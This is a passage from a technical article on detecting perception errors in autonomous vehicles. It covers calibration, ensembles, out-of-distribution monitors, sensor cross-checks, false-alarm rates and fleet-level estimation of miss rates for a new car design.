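A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. To check this, engineers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct detections. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|,$$

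where $n_b$ of the $N$ detections fall into bin $b$. Willers and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the number of bins.

Calibration tends to worsen when conditions change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested several detectors in conditions unlike their training data. One had a calibration error of 0.438 in clear weather and 0.579 at night, and its error stayed above 0.53 in all the adverse conditions. Detectors from the fast YOLO family kept a low error throughout. The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal, and the first detector's probabilities were not useful even in clear weather.

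The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.62. The calculation is trivial for a car's computer. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that the method rescales the scores without changing the predicted class, and that a single number cannot correct errors that differ across the confidence range. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the method assumes validation data from the same distribution as the data in use. Validation data cannot include cars that do not exist yet, so $T$ cannot be fitted to them.

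Calibration is also measured on average, so a detector could be well calibrated over all cars but badly overconfident on a design that makes up 0.1 per cent of them.

Better calibration does not necessarily recover missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two earlier experiments. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another, and at the chosen threshold its errors were mostly missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues improved a detector's calibration in artificial fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. If a car with a new design scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector discards it and the planning software receives an empty lane, with no warning that a car might be there. A manufacturer can at least have the vehicle log low-scoring boxes instead of deleting them.

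### Disagreement among networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Each network processes the same image, and the software compares the outputs. Suppose five networks give an object probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 of being a car, an average of 0.62. This disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, and engineers would hope to see it when the object is a new vehicle design. If all five networks had given 0.62, the average would be the same, but their agreement would suggest an ambiguous image, such as a car in heavy rain.

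*Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. If engineers leave it on in the vehicle and run the network several times on one image, the outputs vary, and the software measures their spread to estimate uncertainty. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a simple addition to an existing network, but one that often underestimates the uncertainty that comes from limited training data.

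Both methods take a lot of computing time. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) notes that the computing time of dropout grows in proportion to the number of passes, which often makes it too slow for driving, and proposes a variant that needs less computation for one family of detectors. At ten passes per frame, a camera that records 24 frames a second would need 240 passes a second. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests a related method that measures how much detections vary when the software alters the objects in the image. On the driving dataset nuImages, the method kept 95 per cent of the correct detections and removed about 32 per cent of the false ones. It ran at 5 frames a second with a large detector on an Nvidia L4 graphics processor. At 110 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels about six metres between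 frames at that rate.

The networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same recordings, so they share the same gaps. If the new design resembles familiar cars, all five may correctly identify it as a car, or all five may miss it. Li and colleagues argue more generally that networks become more alike as they fit more familiar training data, so their disagreement shrinks even on unfamiliar inputs. In their small experiment with three classes, more training data made disagreement worse at spotting unfamiliar images. A carmaker with billions of miles of recordings is close to that situation.

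### Distance from the training data

A different approach is to measure how far an object lies from the training examples. A detector's inner layers turn each object into a list of numbers, its *features*. Engineers compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features usually vary. In the vehicle, the software computes the *Mahalanobis distance* from the features $e(x)$ of a new object to the nearest class:

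$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The monitor flags an object when the distance is large. Finding the distance takes one small calculation per object, which is much less computation than a second pass through the network. According to Ferreira and colleagues, monitors that use several layers need more computing resources, and there is no guideline yet for choosing the best layer. Some monitors save memory by storing only whether each unit was active.

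The weakness is that unfamiliar objects can have familiar features. Li and colleagues trained a small network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance, because telling the three classes apart doesn't require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. Training a car detector likewise pushes the features of two different hatchbacks together, because both are labeled "car".

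*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses language to spot unfamiliar objects. It adds small layers to an already trained lidar detector and trains them to match each object's features to a sentence such as "This object is a car", as encoded by CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. An object counts as unfamiliar if its features match none of the sentences for known object types well. The sentences are encoded in advance, so the vehicle does not need the language model on board.

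The test used nuScenes, with nine rare object types left out of training. The figures below are the share of unknown objects classed as known when the threshold wrongly flagged 5 per cent of known objects. The two columns are for two versions of the same lidar detector.

| Method | Voxel version | Pillar version |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own score | 63.0% | 70.5% |
| Largest softmax probability | 44.6% | 46.0% |
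| Classifier trained on resized familiar objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% |

Kösel and colleagues' method missed the fewest unknown objects on average over the two versions, but it still missed more than a third of them. It is also unlikely to flag a new car design, because the sentence "This object is a car" would still be true.

*Reconstruction error* needs no features from the detector, but it requires an extra network, an autoencoder, which engineers train to compress familiar images and rebuild them. In the vehicle, the software compares each image with its rebuilt version. A large difference suggests that the image contains something the autoencoder has not learned to rebuild. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers used the method in a simulator to anticipate driving errors in unexpected weather. But they warn that the autoencoder and the detector may generalise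 differently, so one may handle an image badly when the other handles it well.

This method also has difficulty with a new car design, because an autoencoder that has learned car shapes in general will probably rebuild it well. On a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a 60-degree view, a large car 60 metres away also covers only about 0.2 per cent of the image, so differences in trees and shadows can easily affect the result more than the car does. Li and colleagues found no dependable link between how well a model describes familiar images and how well it spots unfamiliar ones.

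### Objects that never get a box

Most of these methods score objects that the detector has already found. If the detector misses the new car completely, there is no box to score and no alarm. This is a serious gap, because the running example is about this kind of failure.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual tests understate how often detectors miss unknown objects. In one widely used test, a detector trained on driving images returned no detections in 59 per cent of the images of unknown objects, and the standard scores left those images out. In a cleaned-up version of the test, methods correctly identified about 14 per cent of the unknown objects that resembled known classes, such as foxes for a detector trained to recognise dogs. For the most different objects, the figure was between 3 and 9 per cent. Objects that resembled a known class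 were easier to locate, but the detectors more often mistook them for members of that class.

That pattern is mildly helpful for a new car design, because labelling a new car "car" is correct, whereas labelling a fox "dog" is an error. But labelling a delivery pod "car" could be dangerous if the pod moves unlike any car.

**Consistency over time** can reveal some misses. Besides logging flickering tracks for later study, the vehicle can raise an alarm as soon as a tracked object disappears without a reason. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe a system by Ramanagopal and colleagues that treats a broken track as a possible missed detection. It also maps detections between two side-by-side cameras to find objects that only one of them detected. Checking for broken tracks adds little work because most vehicles already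 run a tracker. The check would suit a police car with flashing lamps, which the detector finds in some frames and misses in others. It cannot catch a design that the detector misses in every frame, because there is no track to break.

**Disagreement between sensors** works even then. The software projects lidar points or radar returns into the camera image and checks whether each solid object in the vehicle's path has a matching camera detection. The sensors are already running, so the check adds only a modest amount of computing. If lidar misses 1 object in 100 independently of the camera, as in the earlier example, the check catches 99 of every 100 objects the camera misses. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks very powerful for geometry but of little use for deciding what an object is.

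The check has its own errors. Fog thins out lidar returns, and radar reflects off bridges and signs as well as cars. Some braking systems therefore give little weight to radar returns from stationary objects, which is dangerous when the object is a stopped car at the end of a queue. A vehicle with only cameras has to rely on overlapping views or movement between frames, and the same detector may process both images and miss the same object in each.

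### Detecting any obstacle, whatever its class

Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*, combined existing parts into an early pipeline for finding obstacles that belong to no known class:

1. A camera network marks the road surface, and the software transfers the marked area into the lidar data.
2. The software groups lidar points that stand on the road into clusters of at least 30 points.
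3. A lidar detector looks for known classes, and the software sets aside every cluster that it explains.
4. CLIP compares the camera image of each remaining cluster with 16 familiar labels, such as "car" and "fire hydrant". If no label reaches a score of 0.25, the cluster counts as an unknown object.

On Waymo recordings, the pipeline found a rubbish container on the road. Bogdoll and colleagues could judge the pipeline only by looking at examples, because Waymo's dataset has labels for just four kinds of object. The 30-point minimum also limits the range, because distant objects return fewer points. Running three networks is a heavy load for a vehicle's computer. Bogdoll and colleagues also suggested using the pipeline to search recordings.

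For a new car design, the most interesting clusters are those the pipeline discards at the last step. If lidar registers a solid object, the lidar detector has no box for it, and CLIP labels it "car", the detector has very probably missed a car.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as penguins, into street scenes, and a second model to check the results and draw boxes around the objects. They then trained an ordinary detector further on these scenes, with one extra class for "unknown". This method requires less computation in the vehicle because it needs no additional network there. On three test sets of real street obstacles, its best versions reached average precisions of 57.6, 29.4 and 39.2 out of 100, compared with 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 for the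 strongest earlier method.

The table compares one version with two other methods. The first, VOS, is an older method that only scores boxes the detector has already drawn. The second is a detector trained only on known classes, with all its boxes counted as "unknown". The table gives the share of unknown objects found, with the number of false detections in brackets.

| Test set | Known classes only | VOS | Extra "unknown" class |
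|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% (144) | 2.9% (17) | 85.2% (471) |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% (6,772) | 39.8% (2,359) | 57.3% (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% (3,932) | 17.3% (921) | 64.6% (2,565) |

The large gain on isolated road obstacles came with a small loss on known classes, where average precision fell from 42.2 to 40.6. RoadObstacle also produced about as many false detections as true ones, too many for a vehicle that would brake for each of them.

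Li and colleagues doubt that an extra class works in general. In their experiment, a network trained with cups and skyscrapers as unknowns also recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice. This is compatible with the result for painted obstacles, since those looked rather like the test obstacles. A new car looks far more like a known car than like an unknown object such as a penguin, so the extra class will rarely apply to it. Li and colleagues also found that training a network to be uncertain about unusual images can reduce accuracy on familiar classes with a new appearance, in one test by more than 10 per cent. Such training could therefore make the detector worse at recognising new car designs, which is what it most needs to do.

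Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, replace object classes with two labels, harmful and harmless. They trained a detector on camera and lidar data from the CARLA simulator to label an object harmful if it lies in a zone ahead of the vehicle. The zone bends with the steering, and its depth in metres is twice the speed in metres per second plus a fixed minimum. At 110 kilometres per hour this gives 61 metres plus the minimum, while the vehicle in the earlier stopping calculation needs 74 metres to stop. The rule would need changing for motorways, and it ignores a pedestrian who is about to step into the zone. Its advantage is that an unfamiliar car in the lane counts as harmful whatever it looks like, provided the detector finds it.

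The evidence for all these methods comes from objects quite unlike a new hatchback. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes five common driving benchmarks, which contain animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) warns that existing tests give too little assurance when new inputs share most of their features with known ones. The rates in the next calculation are therefore assumptions, and are probably optimistic.

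### How many alarms are real

Each equipped vehicle encounters 200 cars a day, of which 0.1 per cent are the new design, or one every five days. Suppose an on-board detector flags 95 per cent of encounters with the new design and wrongly flags 1 per cent of encounters with familiar cars. It raises $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$ correct alarms and $199.8 \times 0.01 \approx 2.0$ false ones a day, so only about 9 per cent of its roughly 2.2 daily alarms are correct.

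In general, if a design has share $q$, and the detector flags a fraction $t$ of its encounters and a fraction $f$ of the familiar ones, the real share of alarms is

$$\frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,f}.$$

| Share of the new design | New design flagged | Familiar cars flagged | Alarms a day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 0.01% (average in the first year) | 95% | 1% | 2.0 | 1% |
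| 1% (a city with a large taxi order) | 95% | 1% | 3.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 5% | 10.1 | 1.2% |

The last row uses rates like those Kösel and colleagues measured for unknown objects. In every row, a better detection rate would hardly help because there are so few new cars to detect, so the outcome depends mainly on the false alarm rate.

Published rates also usually apply to a single detection in a single frame, while the calculation counts whole encounters. A car that stays in view for five seconds appears in 120 frames. If the software flagged 1 per cent of frames at random, 70 per cent of familiar cars would be flagged at least once. Real errors cluster in time, so the true figure would be lower, but engineers still need a rule such as requiring flags in most frames of one second, and this delays the warning.

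### Protecting the current drive

At these rates, a vehicle that braked hard at every alarm would do so needlessly twice a day, when other drivers don't expect it. To reduce this to one needless stop a year, the detector could wrongly flag only 1 in 73,000 familiar cars. None of the published results comes near that. Hard braking therefore needs evidence beyond unfamiliarity that a solid object is in the vehicle's path, such as a lidar cluster that persists for several frames.

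More false alarms are acceptable when the response is milder. If the vehicle slows from 110 to 90 kilometres per hour, its stopping distance on a dry road falls from 74 metres to 52. It would then narrowly avoid a stationary car first detected at 60 metres, instead of hitting it at over 50 kilometres per hour. Slowing at 2 metres per second squared takes less than three seconds, and doing it twice a day has little downside. The vehicle can also increase its following distance.

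Relying more on another sensor is an even milder response. Willers and colleagues suggest giving more weight to parallel sources when a network's confidence is low, which works only if the confidence is well calibrated. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a similar step for uncertain classes. If the software can't decide between "car" and "truck", it can pass on "vehicle", which is enough for braking.

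A handover works only if the driver has enough time to take over. If a driver needs ten seconds to look up and take control, a car at 110 kilometres per hour covers 306 metres in that time, far more than the distance at which it detects a stopped car. Ferreira and colleagues call a handover hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and note that emergency braking may itself be unsafe on a highway. A handover suits a problem that develops slowly, such as a camera that performs worse as fog thickens. In a Level 2 car, the driver is already supposed to be watching the road, so an alert is only a reminder, and two false alerts a day may teach drivers to ignore them.

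A driverless vehicle's strongest response is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stop at the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a fleet of 100,000 vehicles stopped at every alarm, it would make about 219,000 stops a day, some of them in live lanes. It therefore makes sense to reserve this response for a lasting loss of perception, such as when several sensors disagree for many seconds.

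Hodge and colleagues recommend defining the immediate action for each kind of alert before deployment. Rahman and colleagues mention switching to a safer, less capable system. Such a system is hard to build because, as Ferreira and colleagues observe, a simple controller for a complex vehicle often needs the same learned perception that is now in doubt.

### Choosing scenes to record

A 9 per cent hit rate is rather good when an alarm only triggers a recording. An analyst who reviews 1,000 randomly chosen encounters will find one that involves the new design, compared with about 87 in 1,000 randomly chosen alarms. Even with the weaker rates in the last row of the table, the analyst would find about 12 among the alarms. A false alarm takes up a few megabytes and a minute of someone's time, and nobody on the road notices it.

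The fleet of 100,000 vehicles would still raise 219,000 alarms a day. At a minute each, reviewing them all would take about 450 people working eight hours a day. The manufacturer therefore has to sample the alarms, or group similar scenes and look at the largest groups first. It can also compare alarm rates across many vehicles to find a slow change that could not be detected from any single vehicle.

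Recording scenes also allows the use of methods that are too slow to run while driving. For example, an ensemble of ten networks can process a stored scene overnight. The vehicle then needs only a first filter that takes little compute and has a low threshold, because the slower methods can discard most of the false alarms later.

### Unfamiliar does not mean misperceived

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a safety monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, not by the unfamiliar inputs it finds. In their experiments, ranking monitors by out-of-distribution (OOD) detection did not identify the best one for catching errors.

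In the running example, the fleet of 100,000 vehicles encounters the new design 20,000 times a day and misses it 20 times. A perfect detector of the new design would raise 1,000 alarms for every miss. It would also raise no alarm for the 200 daily misses that involve familiar cars. An engineer who wanted to prevent as many misses as possible this week would do better to improve detection in darkness or rain.

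Li and colleagues add that designers usually want a network to be insensitive to changes in appearance. A good detector gives a new car the same label and nearly the same features as an old one. The more similar the features are, the harder it is to tell from them that the car is new.

There are good reasons to record scenes with unfamiliar objects, even if the network detects most of those objects correctly. The network is a hundred times more likely to miss the new design than a familiar car, so unfamiliarity is a useful clue to errors. Willers and colleagues also recommend studying cases in which the network was right but uncertain, since it may have been right by luck. The vehicle has no labels, so it can't observe its own errors directly and can only look for signs of them, such as unfamiliarity.

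Researchers have tried to predict errors directly instead. Rahman and colleagues describe monitors that learn from a detector's past successes and failures, including one that searches the detector's inner layers for places where it probably missed an object. This matches the goal that Guérin and colleagues set. But these monitors learn from failures on past cars, so they face the same distribution shift as the detector.

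The objection is largely right for the current drive, where a physical signal is better. A lidar cluster in the lane without a camera detection points to a probable error, whether the car there is a new design or an old one. Unfamiliarity is more useful to the manufacturer, which can use it to identify designs that deserve attention before many vehicles have missed them.

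## Estimating error rates across the fleet

A fleet can automatically count alarms, hard braking and late detections, but not misses, because a missed car and an empty lane leave the same entry in the log. In the running example, five years after the launch, the 100,000 equipped cars miss the new design about 20 times a day, and the log doesn't distinguish those encounters from the other 20 million. The manufacturer can test whether the sensor data have changed, estimate accuracy from the detector's own output, or produce reference labels for chosen recordings after the drive. It needs reference labels to measure miss rates as low as those in the example, but they cost the most, so it has to choose carefully which recordings to label.

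### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A *two-sample test* checks whether a set of recordings from before release and a set from the field could come from the same distribution. Engineers compute a statistic that grows with the difference between the sets. They conclude that the distribution has changed if the statistic is larger than it would be in, say, 95 of 100 comparisons between sets drawn from the same distribution.

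The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares two sets of data on one number at a time, such as the length of detected cars. For each length, the software finds the share of shorter cars in each set, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. *Maximum mean discrepancy* can compare the sets on many numbers at once. It compares how similar scenes are within each set with how similar they are between the sets, using a similarity function that engineers choose in advance.

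Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. They mark every old scene 0 and every new scene 1, train on part of the data, and measure accuracy on the rest, with equal numbers from each set. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy stays near 50 per cent. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$a^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}),$$

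where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, applied this test to road tests of driverless vehicles in a project between Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. They kept the driving software fixed, so that any difference came from the traffic. They took scenes of 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cut in, trained a network to compress each scene to 64 numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. The classifier distinguished two regions with 66.5 per cent accuracy, but successive weeks in the same region with only 53.4 per cent.

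An accuracy of 53.4 per cent means the total variation distance is at least 0.068. To find out what had changed, Lu and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over each scene and its nearest neighbours, and looked for neighbourhoods that came mostly from one week. These contained more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, or temporary road works. This is probably the test's most useful result for engineers, because they can watch the scenes it identifies.

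With fleet-sized samples, statistical significance hardly matters. In a synthetic example from the same study, a classifier reached only 53.1 per cent, yet the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-36}$ that such a difference would arise by chance. A manufacturer with 20 million encounters a day will find a significant difference in almost everything it tests, so it should look at the size of the difference.

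The new design is hard to detect by that measure because it makes up only 0.1 per cent of encounters. Even if it looks like nothing in the old data, it adds at most 0.001 to the total variation distance. The best possible classifier would tell old encounters from new ones with 50.05 per cent accuracy. Its advantage over guessing would be about one-seventieth of the advantage Lu and colleagues measured between two ordinary weeks, and engineers would need about 6 million held-out encounters to confirm it. An alarm sensitive enough to react to the new design would also go off every week because of ordinary variation.

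The choice of input also limits which errors a test can find. The network in the DiDi study received the positions, speeds and sizes of road users that the vehicle had already detected. No test on such a list can reveal a car that the perception system missed.

### Changed inputs with unchanged performance

The classifier could tell the weeks apart, but performance barely differed between them. Lu and colleagues counted uncomfortable driving rather than missed detections, and it occurred in 6.24 per cent of scenes in one week and 6.08 per cent in the other. Even with 40,000 scenes from each week, chance alone would typically produce a gap of that size.

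The event rate can also rise when the software stays the same. In a larger set of about 90,000 scenes a day, covering many kinds of situation, it rose from 1.10 per cent on the first day to 1.18 per cent on the third, a relative increase of about 7 per cent. Lu and colleagues gave more weight to first-day scenes of the kinds that had become more common by the third day. The reweighted first-day rate came within 1 per cent of the third-day rate, so most of the rise came from the change in the mix of scenes. A manufacturer can use the same correction to compare two software versions that drove in different traffic. Like reweighting in training, it fails for a car design that is absent from the old data.

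In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) distinguish *harmful* shifts, which raise a model's error by more than a set tolerance, from *benign* ones, which don't. They trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered copies, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the alterations they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. Blur and scribbles over the digit look much worse, but the rise in error mostly stayed within the tolerance. How much an image seems to have changed is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will still be accurate on it.

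Monitoring in medicine has the same problem. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose testing first for a change in the data and, only if there is one, for a loss of performance greater than a tolerance $\tau$, followed by a search for the patients affected. That order saves labels in a hospital, but it would be a mistake for a vehicle fleet, where the first test would nearly always detect a change and the new design would almost never be the cause.

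*Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) takes the opposite view of input tests. It argues from a toy image experiment that accuracy inevitably falls once the data are far enough from the training data, and that the system should then stop or hand over to a human. This may be sensible for dense fog or a failing camera, which alter every image, but it doesn't help with one unfamiliar car among a thousand familiar ones.

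### Estimating accuracy from the detector's own output

Engineers can use several methods to estimate a detector's accuracy on unlabelled recordings. One of them, *average thresholded confidence*, uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold. Suppose 90 per cent of the detector's boxes on these data are correct, and 90 per cent have a confidence score above 0.6. Engineers keep 0.6 as the threshold and measure what share of boxes exceed it in the field. If 80 per cent do, they estimate that 80 per cent of the boxes in the field are correct.

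The *box stability score* uses the positions of the predicted boxes instead of the detector's confidence. In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a detector twice on each image, randomly setting some of its internal features to zero in the second run. They paired the boxes from the two runs and averaged the overlap of the pairs. The boxes moved much more on images that the detector handled badly than on images that it handled well.

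To turn the score into an accuracy estimate, they took ten collections of vehicle images and made 50 altered sets from each. They fitted a straight line between stability and average precision on nine collections and used it to predict average precision on the tenth. The detector's true average precision ranged from 25 to 41 out of 100, and the estimates were off by 2.25 points on average, compared with 4.46 for average thresholded confidence.

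Later results were less favourable. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, repeated the comparison with four detectors and added images with simulated noise, blur, snow, frost and fog at five levels of severity. A detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes for each object, and a filter keeps the most confident box and deletes its neighbours. The paper's own method, PCR, uses the deleted boxes to estimate accuracy. If a confident final box had many confident neighbours, the detection is probably right. If a low-confidence final box had neighbours in nearly the same place, the detector has probably settled on a spot with no object, and such boxes are associated with low accuracy.

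The table gives the average error of each method in points of average precision, for vehicles.

| Method | Images with strong colour, contrast or rotation changes | Images with noise, blur, snow or fog | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

An error of 4.6 points is far too large for the running example, because missing every car of the new design would lower average precision by only about 0.1 points. Restricting the estimate to recordings of the new design doesn't help, because a rise in the miss rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the share of cars found by only 0.1 percentage points. Like most on-board flags, these scores also leave out cars that never get a box.

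These methods also depend on a relationship between score and accuracy that engineers fit on artificially altered images. This relationship may not hold for real changes of another kind. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of shift detection also rely on such images.

Label-free estimates are better suited to large losses, such as those from a batch of misaligned cameras or the first winter in a new country. They can also help choose images for people to label. *Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection* proposed this in 2018, on the reasoning that if a detector's boxes hardly move when noise is added to an image, the detector already handles that image and would learn little from having it labeled.

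### Reference labels made after the drive

*Auto-labelling* produces reference labels offline, using larger models than a vehicle could run and frames recorded after the moment being labelled. The later frames make the biggest difference. Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary car at 110 kilometres per hour, and its detector first finds the car at 59 metres. When the car is 15 metres away, it fills much of the image and the labelling model can easily locate it. Because the car didn't move, this also gives its position in all the earlier frames. If the car was in view from 120 metres, the detector missed it for two seconds. For a moving car, the software traces its track backwards from the later frames.

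According to Abbaspour and colleagues, such pipelines label objects, lanes, traffic lights and signs, and another program checks the quality of the labels. Experts still review difficult scenes, such as those in bad weather or where road users hide one another.

The labelling model makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly reports a miss in 1 of 10,000 encounters, perhaps because it labelled a reflection as a car. The true miss rate for familiar cars is 1 in 100,000, so about ten of every eleven reported misses would be false. A million encounters would produce about 110 reports, and one person could correct the errors by checking each report for a minute, which would take about two hours.

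The opposite mistake is harder to find, because nothing draws attention to a car that both the detector and the labelling model overlooked. People have to check some encounters chosen at random, including those in which the labelling model found nothing wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine their few labels with the many automatic ones. Let $\tilde\ell$ be 1 if the labelling model reports a miss and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell$ be the same for a person. With $N$ automatically labelled encounters and $n$ others that both have labelled, the simplest estimate of the miss rate is

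$$\hat m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde\ell_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i\right).$$

The first sum is the automatic estimate and the second corrects its average error.

In the three months after the launch, the fleet encounters the new design about 47,000 times. Suppose the labelling model finds 38 misses in these encounters, or 0.8 per 1,000. People check another 3,000 encounters and find three misses, of which the labelling model found two. The correction for the one it didn't find is 1 in 3,000, or 0.3 per 1,000, so the estimate is 1.1 per 1,000. Its standard error is about 0.36 per 1,000, compared with 0.58 for the 3,000 human labels alone.

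Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) build a monitoring method on this estimate in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The estimate's main advantage is that it is right on average however bad the labelling model is, as long as people label a random sample. A bad labelling model only makes it less precise. They point out that methods with no human labels need assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

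### How many encounters to check

If the miss rate for the new design is 1 in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss, by the rule of three. At a minute each, this takes 50 hours.

All 3,000 of those encounters have to involve the new design. Because it makes up 0.1 per cent of traffic, a random sample would need about 3 million encounters to include that many, and checking them all would take about 25 people working for a year. In the first year after the launch, when the average share is 0.01 per cent, the random sample would have to be ten times as large.

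Watching the overall miss rate is even less efficient. The rate rises from $p_0 = 1.0$ to $p_1 = 1.1$ per 100,000. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise, which statisticians call 80 per cent *power*. The number of encounters it must check is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 65 \text{ million}.$$

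The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 80 per cent chance of detection. The fleet has that many encounters in just over three days, but a person or a machine has to label each one. The formula also assumes that the manufacturer knows the old rate exactly. In the test year before release, the manufacturer measured it only to within about 23 per cent, so a rise of a tenth would be smaller than the uncertainty in the old rate.

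| What the manufacturer wants to see | Which encounters it checks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss of the new design | Only those with the new design | 3,000 |
| At least one miss of the new design | On-board alarms, 9 per cent of them real | 34,000 |
| At least one miss of the new design | Random | 3 million |
| A rise in the overall miss rate | Random | 65 million |

The second row assumes that a missed car triggers an alarm as often as a detected one, which is optimistic.

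A single miss in 3,000 encounters is weak evidence by itself, because a design exactly at the monitoring plan's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one with a probability of 26 per cent. Two or more misses are stronger evidence, since their probability is only 4 per cent at the threshold rate but 80 per cent at the example's rate of 1 in 1,000. The same 3,000 encounters can therefore test the monitoring plan's claim with roughly the error rates that a test of the overall rate would need 65 million to achieve.

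### Searching for the new design

The manufacturer therefore has to search for the design. The fleet passes 3,000 cars of the new design within a month of the launch, so lack of exposure isn't the obstacle.

Engineers can also find the new design using the vehicle-recognition software and registration records that define the slices. They first have to train the software on photographs of the design, and they can use the records only where the law allows a manufacturer to look up number plates. Regional registration figures show where the design sells best, so engineers can take more recordings from those regions.

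Engineers can search for a new car design by text or image without training a category for it. A model such as CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and software returns the images whose numbers are closest to those of the query. An engineer can type "small car with a closed rear and no rear window" or submit press photographs of the car. In a text query, a description works better than the car's name, because the search model may have been trained before the car came out.

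If nobody knows what to look for, engineers can start from the old data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a labelled set of old images and an unlabelled mixture of old and new ones. It first marks the images farthest from the old data as new, then repeatedly adds the closest neighbours of those already marked. In tests on general photographs, it performed nearly as well as methods that had labels for both sets. Those tests used visible changes such as image corruption, artistic styles and generated pictures, so finding one car model among a thousand others would probably be much harder.

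If the search index contains only boxes that the released detector drew, none of these searches can retrieve a car that the detector never found. The 3,000 retrieved encounters could then include late detections but no complete misses, which would make the design look safer than it is. Engineers should build the index from whole frames or from boxes that the labelling model drew. They should also compare the retrieved scenes with the fleet's usual mix of distance, weather and lighting, because searches tend to return clear, close views in daylight.

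### Why a weekly test produces false alarms

Monitoring goes on for years, but an ordinary statistical test has its stated false alarm rate only if it is run once. If nothing has changed and an engineer runs a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate on each week's new recordings, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93 per cent.

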